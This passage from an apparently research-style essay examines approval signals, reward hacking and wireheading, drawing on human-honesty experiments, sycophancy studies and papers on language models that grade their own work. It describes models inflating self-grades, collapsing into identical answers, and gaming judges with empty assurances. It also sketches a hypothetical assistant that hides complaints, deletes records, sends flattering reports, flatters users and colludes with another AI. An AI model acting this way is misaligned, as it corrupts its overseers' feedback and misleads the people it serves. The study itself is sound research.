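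These studies measure bias, and a biased judge isn't necessarily easy to cheat. Sharing a network with the classifier might even make deliberate cheating harder, because the assistant has to recognise a mistake to exploit it deliberately, and it may not recognise one it also makes. Training can exploit the mistake anyway. If the classifier overrates plans that sound confident, training will make the assistant sound more confident even if it never notices the connection.

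### What an outside judge can't see

People make mistakes too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. The system works out a reward function that would explain the person's choices, then uses reinforcement learning to get more of that reward. A robot hand therefore only had to look as if it was holding a ball, and raters were fooled when it hovered between the ball and the camera. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

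Google DeepMind (2020) later wrote that the agent had learned to fool its human evaluator. That is a fair description of the result, but the agent didn't need to intend to deceive anyone. Training strengthened whatever looked like grasping, and hovering in front of the camera looked enough like it. An outside judge can therefore fail without flattery, threats or a clever opponent, just because it is looking from the wrong angle.

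Gao and colleagues use the robot hand as an example of an error that their experiments don't measure. Their curves show how far the proxy's scores depart from the judge's, but the judge's scores may also differ from what people really want. A classifier inside the robot would have made the same mistake if it had learned from the same people's judgments of the same clips. To do better, it would have needed other information, such as readings from touch sensors or the robot's own estimate of where the ball was.

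Dana faces the same difficulty when her assistant recommends a pension. She sees only a summary of the contract, which the assistant has read. The better the assistant gets at finance, the less her approval will depend on whether the recommendation is good, because she can't check most of it. Her accountant could check more, but she would have to pay him by the hour.

Human attention is scarce even for simple tasks. In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. Nobody watched most of what the robot did, whereas a classifier can score every action.

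People also get tired, enjoy praise and have things to lose. An assistant that manages Dana's bills and reads her private messages could pressure her in ways that wouldn't work on a program. But an outside judge could be software, which wouldn't have these human weaknesses but would have others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists research in which AI judges favoured an answer because of its length, its emotional tone or the order in which they saw it. Those biases would be easier to exploit than Dana's fear of losing her savings, and exploiting them wouldn't require threats.

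### Reading intentions

The main advantage of an internal classifier is that it may be able to identify what the agent is trying to do. If the robot's own model of the scene put the ball 10 centimetres behind its fingers, a classifier that could read that model would detect the fake grasp, which people watching the clip would miss. Similarly, a classifier with access to the assistant's beliefs could detect that the assistant expects the pension to perform badly. The classifier needs access to the assistant's internal states and has to interpret them correctly, so running on the assistant's machine isn't enough.

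One reader of Byrnes's work objected that this only moves the problem, because an agent that learns to avoid getting caught by people could also learn to produce whatever pattern the classifier labels as sincere. Byrnes partly agreed, since his own pessimistic argument also applies to some rewards that depend on thoughts, such as the curiosity bonus.

The objection seems right but incomplete. Nothing in the overoptimization experiments suggests that a classifier is safe from exploitation just because it reads thoughts. But faking sincerity may be harder than faking good behaviour, because the assistant might confuse itself if it disguised the beliefs it uses to plan, as it might if it faked its observations. This protection is weaker if the assistant can keep one set of beliefs for planning and another for the classifier to read. A classifier that reads only a few internal signals would be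 easier to satisfy than one that reads the beliefs that guide the assistant's actions.

### Keeping up with the agent

Designers can also retrain a classifier as the agent changes. Leike and colleagues recommend giving feedback while the agent is learning, so that people can correct a loophole before the agent builds its whole strategy around it. Retraining works for outside models too, but a classifier that reads the agent's beliefs needs it more, because training the agent can also change how it represents those beliefs.

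Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose designers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same from round to round, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k.

Going from one round to four adds 1.39βd, and the designers would need sixteen rounds in total to add that much again. Retraining also doesn't change the damage from random noise, because that damage is part of α.

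Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences about the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimized the language model again. Overoptimization tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the gold model. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than their other ways of managing the data. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and no method had eliminated overoptimization after four.

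These experiments tested retraining under easier conditions than Dana would face. A gold model supplied all the preferences, so the language model couldn't choose when they were given, improve the judge's mood or hide the evidence. Each round of retraining with Dana would correct the mistakes she notices, but it would also teach the classifier any she makes herself.

Another critic of Byrnes argued that the judges don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which the critic admitted is still quite a high bar. Byrnes replied that he was only predicting what such an AI would want, whether or not it ever felt safe enough to act on that desire. A judge that catches most cheating might therefore deter Dana's assistant from cheating for years, even though the assistant would still want to cheat.

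Using both kinds of judge would help most if they made different mistakes. If Dana and the classifier each passed 1 in 1,000 bad plans and their errors were independent, only 1 in a million would get past both. But the classifier learned from Dana's ratings, so a plan that fools one may well fool the other, just as the hovering hand would have fooled both. Calling Dana's sister about the cancelled lunch might add more protection than another 1,000 ratings, because the assistant doesn't control what her sister says.

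## Do people cheat their own sense of approval?

The commenter who questioned Byrnes thought that the human approval signal works because people can't edit their minds. People do behave better in private than pure self-interest would predict. But they have many ways to escape disapproval or get approval with little effort, and most of these don't involve editing their minds.

### Lying about a die roll

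Economists can measure honesty in a group even when no individual can get caught. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid according to it. The experimenter can't tell whether any particular person lied, but knows that a large, honest group would report each number about equally often.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies that used die rolls, coin tosses and similar draws, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. On a scale from 0 (the group earns what honest people would earn) to 1 (everyone claims the top prize), the average was 0.234. If a die paid £1 for a one and £6 for a six, an honest group would average £3.50 each, a group in which everyone claimed a six would get £6 each, and a typical group would average just under £4.10. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

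Larger prizes made almost no difference, although the most that people could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. Practice didn't make people greedier either. In some studies they reported up to 50 times, and repeated reports were, if anything, lower. An agent learning to exploit a weakness in its conscience would have reported higher numbers with practice.

But not all the participants were honest. In almost all the experiments with six outcomes, more people reported the second-highest one than chance would predict. Claiming a five pays less than claiming a six, but it also looks less suspicious.

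Abeler and colleagues tested the reasons with more than 1,600 new participants. In one experiment, people drew from an urn to win a prize. When the researchers raised the share of winning draws from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied to get the prize rose by almost 30 percentage points. A lie is easier to hide among many true claims. If 20 people out of 100 falsely claim to have won, two-thirds of the claims are false when there are 10 real winners, but only a quarter are when there are 60.

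In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could check afterwards whether people had reported it truthfully. People lied less, even though the researchers kept them anonymous to reassure them that lying would have no later consequences. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Of the explanations they tested, only those that combined both wishes fitted the results.

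The wish to look honest protects only weakly against cheating, because it fades when cheating is unlikely to arouse suspicion. The wish to be honest is closer to what designers would want from an internal classifier, but we can't tell from the experiments where it comes from. It could be something like Approval Reward, but Abeler and colleagues also mention religious belief, concern for one's self-image and reluctance to defy whoever is asking. Also, $50 is a small temptation compared with what a powerful AI might gain.

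### Why a hidden lie can still feel bad

Byrnes thinks the feeling of being seen can outlast the belief that somebody is watching. When a person considers doing something a friend would hate, the situation resembles earlier ones in which they got caught, which is enough to trigger some displeasure. Being certain that the friend won't find out doesn't remove the feeling right away. Similarly, someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious even though they know the spider can't get out. Byrnes says the effect may be very small, and he is confident of it only in the short term.

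His explanation depends on a theory of the brain from *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He believes that the cortex and several other areas learn from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain genetically specified drives. The part of the brain that works out that nobody will know is therefore separate from the part that issues the reward, and can't directly change the reward. All of this is still a hypothesis.

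If the hypothesis is right, the commenter was partly right. People can't rewrite the circuit that rewards approval, but it responds to what they notice, imagine and believe, and they have a good deal of control over that.

### Five ways to miss disapproval

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five reasons why another person's suffering may fail to trigger sympathy, and he thinks disapproval can fail to register for the same reasons. Suppose Dana has let her sister down and doesn't want to feel bad about it.

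- She can avoid thinking about her sister, perhaps by leaving her messages unread.
- She can think about the situation without picturing a person who has feelings, for example by treating it as a scheduling problem.
- She can start to see her sister as an enemy, whose annoyance doesn't hurt and may even be satisfying.
- She can decide that her sister's opinion isn't important.
- She can persuade herself that her sister doesn't really mind.

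All of these change what reaches the approval circuit or how strongly it reacts, and none requires brain surgery. They can also happen unintentionally, because Dana's thoughts will tend to drift towards whatever stops the discomfort.

Byrnes suspects that a person can start to see a sister as an enemy in a moment. He compares this with hunger, where one group of brain cells is active when we are hungry, another when we are full, and each inhibits the other. He guesses that "friend" and "enemy" work similarly. Someone might feel like a friend when we think about one thing they did and like an enemy when we think about another, and the feeling can switch back and forth quickly. Dana might only need to dwell on an old grievance to start seeing her sister as an enemy.

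Byrnes suggests that eye contact raises physiological arousal, which makes another person's disapproval feel worse. People who look down or cover their faces when embarrassed may be reducing the signal at its source, though he says this could also be a separate instinct or a custom.

People have so many ways to avoid their own disapproval that it's surprising they feel it as often as they do. Byrnes raises the same puzzle about sympathy, since the easiest response to a suffering friend is to think about something else. One of his answers is that anxiety forces our attention back to what we would rather ignore. People also enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, because others would admire that, and they love particular people or are just interested in them. All this would also keep Dana thinking about her sister. She might lie awake picturing her sister's face, however much she wanted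 to stop. So people may stay honest with themselves partly because they have poor control over their attention, which is a much narrower limit than being unable to edit their minds.

### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith described both our internal judge and how people evade it in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought that we judge our own conduct by imagining how it would look to an impartial spectator who knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome. He also thought that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that only a vain and shallow person takes much pleasure in praise for something they didn't do.

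Smith's spectator is a good model for an approval classifier because it can disagree with the crowd, but Smith didn't think it was hard to cheat. In his account, before we act, we want something too much to judge our conduct fairly. Afterwards we are calmer, but thinking badly of ourselves is so unpleasant that we often deliberately turn away from the facts that would count against us. Smith blamed this self-deceit for half the disorders of human life.

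His remedy was to set the standard before we are tempted. We notice how ugly revenge looks when other people take it, and we form a general rule against it. When we are angry ourselves, we already have the rule, and it is harder to distort than a judgment made in the moment. This works because we can judge strangers without having a stake in the outcome.

Smith also thought that the imagined spectator needs real ones to keep it alert. He warned that our moral feelings are most easily corrupted when an indulgent, partial spectator is close by and an impartial one is far away.

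### Choosing a kinder audience

People who drift towards admiring friends, or surround themselves with flatterers once they are powerful, bring about the situation Smith warned of. They can do this without planning to, and they may never notice that the standard has dropped.

Much of this is ordinary behavior, and it would be odd to call all of it cheating. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, or even make a show of annoying them. He thinks people who see themselves as rebelling against society are usually following the norms of some other group, and that their audience may consist of film characters or historical figures. Someone who leaves a cruel or narrow-minded circle of friends may come to judge themselves more fairly. The change is cheating only if the person picks the new audience because it will approve of anything.

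People can also get a sense of approval from an imagined audience, which is even easier to arrange. Byrnes noticed that when somebody important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it. He now thinks he is imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it. He calls the habit a waste of time, since he already knows what the post says and rereading it gets him no further approval. This is about as close as people normally come to triggering their own sense of approval directly, and they usually lose only a few minutes to it.

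### Flattering chatbots

Until recently, anyone who wanted constant approval had to find people willing to give it, but chatbots have made it much easier to get. Researchers use the word sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 online forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them.

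Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one of them, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that took their side, and others got one that didn't. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves as more in the right than the others did, by about one point on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply.

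The experiments compared flattery with criticism, so they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery alone. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot because they found people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people said they would do about a conflict, not what they did.

The flattered participants often described the chatbot as objective, fair or honest, so they may have thought they were consulting something like Smith's impartial spectator rather than seeking praise. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, that people who discussed political topics with chatbots saw the flattering ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. After brief conversations with the flattering chatbots, participants held more extreme views and were more inclined to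 think themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warning people about flattery reduces its effect on them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but it didn't reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. They also felt about as understood and validated as people who saw no warning.

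The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. The warning could have reduced people's sense of being right by up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, slightly more than the smallest effect the researchers had decided would matter. Still, the pattern resembles what Byrnes says about hidden wrongdoing. People hold back from lying even when they know nobody can catch them, and they still seem to be swayed by a chatbot they know flatters everyone. A sense of approval that depends little on what a person knows would explain both the restraint and the susceptibility to flattery.

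*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who felt that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Others worried that constant validation could lead people to cut off friends and family. But some valued the support, including for people with severe depression or past trauma. Even flattery isn't always a corruption, because it may make people who judge themselves far too harshly more accurate. The reactions come from users' own accounts, which don't show how common each one is.

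### When people can press the button

A few experiments have given animals and people direct access to a reward. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into their own brains. Some rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour when the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area. They soon stopped when the researchers turned off the current.

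The psychiatrist Robert Heath, whose experiments on patients later drew severe ethical criticism, gave people similar devices. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described a man with narcolepsy who pressed a button for the septal area because it felt good and helped him stay awake. Another patient had several buttons and most often pressed one that made him feel he was about to recall a memory. He never quite did, which frustrated him. Another of his buttons was more pleasant, so frequent pressing doesn't prove that someone is enjoying it.

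*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to treat chronic pain and found that it also produced erotic sensations. She came to use it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. She also tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

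These cases involve reward in general, not approval. The current bypassed the brain's usual evaluation of whether something good had happened, so neither the rats nor the patients had to imagine that anyone admired them. We also can't infer from these cases how many people would seek out such a device. The woman had wanted relief from pain, and doctors publish case reports about unusual patients. Many people live with brain stimulators without anything like this happening.

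They do suggest that people are usually protected from wireheading partly because they lack physical access to it. Once the woman had access, her other desires weren't strong enough to stop her, although her pleas to her family suggest that she still had them. Before she had the device, she didn't crave it and so had nothing to resist, which fits Byrnes's view that people learn to want a reward by experiencing it.

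### What a self-modifying AI would lack

An AI that can edit its own files can change itself without outside help. It could also test an edit on a copy of itself and keep a backup in case the result was bad. People can't do this with their consciences, so they have a reason for caution that an AI might not share.

An AI might also have much better control over its attention and memory. Dana can't reliably stop thinking about her sister, but the mail rule her assistant set up blocks every complaint from reaching the assistant's classifier. An AI could delete memories too. Abeler and colleagues note that a person who remembered their report but not the true roll would have to judge their own honesty as an outsider would. They consider this unlikely in a short experiment, but an assistant could delete the record of what it did and keep the flattering report it sent to Dana.

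Even an AI that doesn't modify itself might lack the experiences that make a hidden lie feel bad. Children lie badly at first, and they get caught for years before they become good at it. If Byrnes is right, adults feel uneasy about lies they could get away with partly because those lies resemble ones that could be discovered. An AI that was already a skilled liar when its approval signal began to shape it would have fewer experiences of getting caught to generalise from. Designers could try to supply those experiences in training, or build a classifier that ignores the chance of discovery when it scores a plan.

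Other human limits could also apply to an AI. An AI that depends on people for electricity, hardware and permission to keep running has a practical reason to avoid getting caught, much as people fear losing their friends or jobs. False beliefs would also make its other plans go wrong. And it might have desires it doesn't want to lose, as people do, though the woman's case suggests these may not hold it back once the reward is within reach.

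An AI could also share the human weaknesses that require no self-modification. If Dana's assistant weighs the opinions of other AI systems, it could consult one that praises everything. Knowing that the praise is automatic might not lower its score, just as the warning banner had little effect on the people who read it. The classifier would need to account for how often each adviser disapproves.

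## What have AI systems done when they could influence their own scores?

Language models can easily score their own work, and since 2025 several research groups have trained models on such scores, usually because human labels are expensive. Most of these scores were meant to track whether an answer is correct, and nobody tried to give a model a desire for approval. Still, the results show what happens when training can raise a score without improving the work.

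### Models that set their own grades

The closest test of a self-produced reward comes from Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They first worked out when controlling a reward beats doing the task. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 that depend on what it observes. Task actions affect the observation only by changing the world, as when Dana's assistant pays a bill and a receipt arrives. A manipulating action affects the observation directly, as when the assistant forges the receipt. Africa and Ting prove that manipulation is always the better choice if three conditions hold:

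- Manipulating always gives the maximum reward of 1.
- No task action gives an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1.
- The agent can manipulate in every situation.

The proof compares two totals. Let γ (the Greek letter gamma) be the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later, so a reward two steps later counts for γ², and so on. An agent that manipulates at every step gets

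1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is the highest total possible. An agent that does one step of honest work first gets at most r for that step, and afterwards at most the same total delayed by a step:

r + γ / (1 − γ).

The first total is larger by at least 1 − r. If honest work scores 0.7, delaying manipulation by one step lowers the agent's total by at least 0.3. In the earlier ten-step example, editing the classifier used up a step, so an assistant that planned only three steps ahead left it alone. Here the agent gives up no reward by manipulating, so even one that cares only about its next reward would do it.

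The proof describes the best policy for an agent that maximizes the reward it receives. It doesn't tell us whether training would produce such a policy, so Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to find out. The models learned to tell whether a film review was positive, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarize a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

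- **Control:** the model answers, and an outside check of the answer sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades its own answer, but the outside check still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and then grades its own answer, and its grade is the reward.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the model's control over the reward.

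When Llama graded its own summaries for reward (the Selfgrade condition), its reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average measured quality. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the Honest condition, which separated the grade from the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries but was close to zero or negative for the other two tasks.

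Some of the remaining overconfidence may come from the measure. Africa and Ting scored summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary, but a decent summary can use quite different words. A model that rated such a summary 0.7 would look overconfident even if most readers agreed with the rating. This doesn't explain the gap between the two conditions, because both used the same measure.

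Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks when it set its own reward, but Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while also inflating its grades. This may be because Mistral initially gave its correct answers higher grades, so training on those grades also made correct answers more likely.

This counts as wireheading in the sense used here, because the model sets its reward high however good or bad its answer is. But it didn't have to break into anything or change any code, because the researchers asked it for a number and used that as the reward. Training pressure is enough to explain the result. A model that happens to write a high grade gets a high reward and becomes more likely to write one again, even if it doesn't understand what the grade is for. By contrast, an assistant that lowers its own approval threshold would have to find the setting, work out what it does and decide to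 change it.

The researchers say in an online summary, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, that they don't consider this a huge concern at present, because developers usually filter self-evaluation data before training on it. They expect more trouble if models learn continuously from their own evaluations without supervision. They also warn that separating grades from rewards may stop working once models understand their situation. A model might inflate its grades to persuade people to deploy it, even if the grades never affect its reward.

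A reader asked whether two models that graded each other would also inflate their grades. The reply was that they probably would, though it might take harder tasks to show this, and that it would be an indirect form of wireheading, in which the signal passes through the other model before it returns. Dana's assistant could get the same benefit by praising an AI adviser that learns to praise it in return.

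### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Other researchers have used internal signals that a model can't raise just by writing down a number. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for being confident. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An even spread of probability means no confidence in any particular token, and confidence grows as more of the probability goes to one token. The reward was the distance from an even spread, averaged over the whole answer.

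Rewarding a model for its own confidence can improve its mathematics, because confidence and correctness often go together. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters this way on 7,500 problems, without showing it any correct answers. Its accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose from 67 to 79 percent, compared with 83 percent when it was trained on the correct answers instead.

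A model can also learn from agreement among its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every attempt that matched the most common answer. At first the model improved about as fast as one that learned from the true answers. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, however, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward suddenly jumped.

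The collapsed model wrote what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This was an ideal way to maximize the reward, since 32 identical answers always agree. Solving the problems would also have produced agreement, but it was harder.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that learned science by the same voting method. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in some water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward. The model could still do the calculations, but training had taught it not to use them in its final answer, which determined the score.

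A judge that also read the working would have noticed the contradiction, but training might then have changed the working too.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five internal rewards based on confidence or agreement. They tried many training settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The type of failure depended on the reward. A reward that multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer favoured very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product. Rewards that averaged the model's certainty over the answer encouraged repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

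In their explanation, all these rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to say. In the voting method, the most common answer has some probability p, and so odds of p / (1 − p). Fully optimizing the current reward would multiply those odds by a fixed number, which depends on how strongly the training method holds the model to its earlier behavior.

Suppose the number is 3 and the most common answer starts with a probability of 40 percent. Its odds triple from 0.67 to 2, then 6, then 18, so its probability rises to 67, 86 and 95 percent. Real training moves in the same direction, but in smaller steps. The calculation is the same whether or not the answer is right, so training improves the model when the answer is right and makes the mistake more likely when it is wrong.

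He and colleagues checked this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether or not it was correct. An approval signal that relied on the agent's confidence could do the same. If Dana's assistant starts out slightly inclined to think she likes long reports, rewarding it for confidence would make it more certain without any new evidence from Dana.

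### When the shortcut becomes attractive

Models trained on a small set of problems can avoid collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, models that practised on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those given 512 or more learned to exploit the reward, even though all were trained for the same number of steps. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model with only a few problems soon settles on an answer to each. All its attempts then agree, so it has nothing left to learn from the reward. A steady supply of new problems keeps pushing the model towards a trick that works on all of them.

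*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to connections between problems, because training on one problem also changes how the model answers others. Some of these connections protect against collapse, so adding data doesn't always cause it, and the size of the training set is only a rough guide to the risk. A personal assistant would keep encountering new situations, so the results from large training sets are more relevant to it than the reassuring results from 32 problems.

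Shafayat and colleagues also found that exploitation took much longer to appear when they trained only on the easiest third of the competition problems. They think that when problems are hard, it is easier for a model to agree with itself than to learn the solutions. Africa and Ting saw the most grade inflation in summaries, where quality is least clear-cut. Both conditions apply to approval, since pleasing people can be difficult and there is often no definite right answer.

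It is hard to say whether these models were gaming or tampering. The rule that rewarded agreement never changed, which suggests gaming. But the models also supplied the votes that decided which answer counted as correct, so they were corrupting their own feedback. When the same network produces the answers and the standard for judging them, training that changes one can change the other. The training process explains the results for both confidence and agreement without any plan to cheat.

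### Models that approve their own answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested a setup closer to an approval classifier, which reads something and judges it. A model wrote a solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers then asked the same model whether the answer was correct and rewarded it according to the probability it gave to "Yes", without ever showing it the true answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent, nearly matching a model that learned from the true answers.

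When Rentschler and Roberts kept training the model, its reward continued to rise but its accuracy dropped sharply. The model repeated its final answer excessively and filled its solutions with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They think the model was exploiting the judge's tendency to agree with whatever it read. Adding three other language models as judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found empty arguments that most of the judges accepted.

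Showing the judge the true answer for 1 percent of the problems helped much more, and the late collapse largely disappeared. This is encouraging for an approval signal that sometimes receives a person's real verdict. But unlike the true answer to a math problem, Dana's verdict may be mistaken, or the assistant may have influenced it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, made the cheating easier to measure by keeping the model bad at its task. Zhou had it answer school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, so it got only about 20 percent right. The model judged its own answers, and Zhou trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. After training, the model accepted 94 percent of its answers, up from 72 percent, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

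The gap between approval and accuracy follows from a simple formula. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m.

Since f can't be more than 1, the gap can't be more than 1 − a. A model that gets 20 percent of its answers right can receive up to 80 percentage points of unearned approval, while one that gets 90 percent right can receive at most 10. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they made far fewer mistakes and the gap fell to between 9 and 13 points. A competent assistant could therefore gain less unearned approval from a careless judge. But it might also be given the hardest tasks, where it would make more mistakes.

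The judge in this experiment was the model itself, so training might have made it more lenient without making the answers more persuasive. Zhou tested this by showing the answers to the judge from before training, which accepted 65 percent of the untrained model's wrong answers and 89 percent of the trained model's. The wrong answers had become more convincing, which makes this a case of gaming. On average, the ones that fooled the judge became shorter, not more elaborate, and they were neatly laid out with mistakes in the arithmetic.

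They also fooled judges that were not used in training. Zhou had three models from different developers check the answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three passed it. In the most cautious of three runs, this panel accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards. An agent that learns to satisfy its internal classifier may therefore also learn, unintentionally, to satisfy other judges.

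When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the true answers and left the rest of the training unchanged, the gap between approval and accuracy didn't grow, so the source of the reward made the difference. The judge's method also mattered. It accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers when it recalculated the problem while looking at a proposed answer, but about 1 percent when it had to commit to its own answer first. Seeing the proposed answer apparently biased its supposedly independent calculation. Questions of approval seldom have a single right answer that a judge could work out in advance, so this remedy would be harder to apply to Dana's assistant.

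### Fixed and updated scorers

An agent's scorer can stay fixed or change as the agent learns, and experiments seem to give conflicting results about which is safer. Zhao and colleagues compared the two by taking the confidence score either from the original model or from the model in training. After about 100 steps, the model learned to exploit the fixed scorer by ending its answer with a second problem that it had already solved, presumably because the scorer was very confident about that text. Its answers got much longer and its accuracy collapsed. With the updated scorer, training remained stable.

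Shafayat and colleagues found the reverse. They had the original model vote on the answers before training, stored the results and rewarded the model being trained for matching them. Training was much more stable than when the changing model voted, and the final performance was similar.

Another approach uses a separate judge. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained one model to invent difficult tasks, a second to solve them and a third to judge the solutions. In every round, they updated the judge on pairs of answers rather than on its own verdicts. One answer in each pair was very likely to be better because of how it was produced. In some pairs, the better answer came from the model trained to solve tasks and the worse one from the model trained only to invent them. In others, the better answer came from splitting a task into easier parts. The system kept improving for at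 least ten rounds, while the rival methods they tested got worse after two.

| Study | What produced the score | With a fixed scorer | With an updated scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model's confidence | Exploited after about 100 steps | Stable in this test |
| Shafayat and colleagues | The most common answer | Stable | Accuracy collapsed |
| Rentschler and Roberts | The model's verdict on its answer | About the same accuracy as with an updated one | High accuracy, then a late collapse |
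| Chu and colleagues | A separate judge | Weaker results overall | Improved for at least ten rounds |

The first two results are less contradictory than they look because the studies used different kinds of fixed scorer. Shafayat and colleagues scored the model against a stored list of answers. Some of those answers were wrong, but the model could only match them or fail to, and nothing it wrote could change them. Zhao and colleagues used a program that would score any text, so the model could search for texts that the program overrated. A fixed approval classifier is much more like that program. It has to score plans that nobody has thought of yet, so freezing it wouldn't make it as safe as a stored list.

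Updating the scorer also carries a risk if it learns from the agent's votes, because the agent can then raise its score by changing the standard. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their test, but He and colleagues later found that the same confidence reward also degraded in their training runs, though more slowly than most. The stability that Zhao and colleagues saw may not last through longer training or carry over to other models.

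Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried a compromise in which a second copy of the model supplies the answers to match. After each step, the new copy is a weighted average of the old copy and the model in training:

new copy = α × old copy + (1 − α) × current model.

If α were 0.99 throughout, the original model would still make up about 37 percent of the copy after 100 steps, so a trick that suddenly appears in the model takes a while to affect the standard. Training was more stable than with the comparison methods, and accuracy in mathematics was about 3 percent higher on average. But the method only slows the feedback loop and doesn't stop it, because the copy eventually learns whatever the model keeps doing.

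Chu and colleagues removed more of the feedback loop, since the judge's own scores never decided which answer it should prefer. This resembles the earlier idea of updating Dana's classifier only on her real reactions, but the assistant can influence those reactions by choosing what Dana sees, while the solver in *J-Zero* had no way to influence the labels on purpose.

Self-judgment also works better when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues trained models on a puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target, and had them check their own solutions. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model exploited its own checking, but they then recovered and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. Checking whether a sum comes to 24 is much easier than checking whether Dana will still be glad of an assistant's advice in a year.

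### Programs that changed their own code

An outside training algorithm made all the changes to these models, so none of them could choose to edit itself. A few programs have had more freedom to change themselves. The best-known early example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. It searched for useful rules of thumb and gave each a score for its worth, which affected how much the program used it. The rules could also examine and change other parts of the program, including each other.

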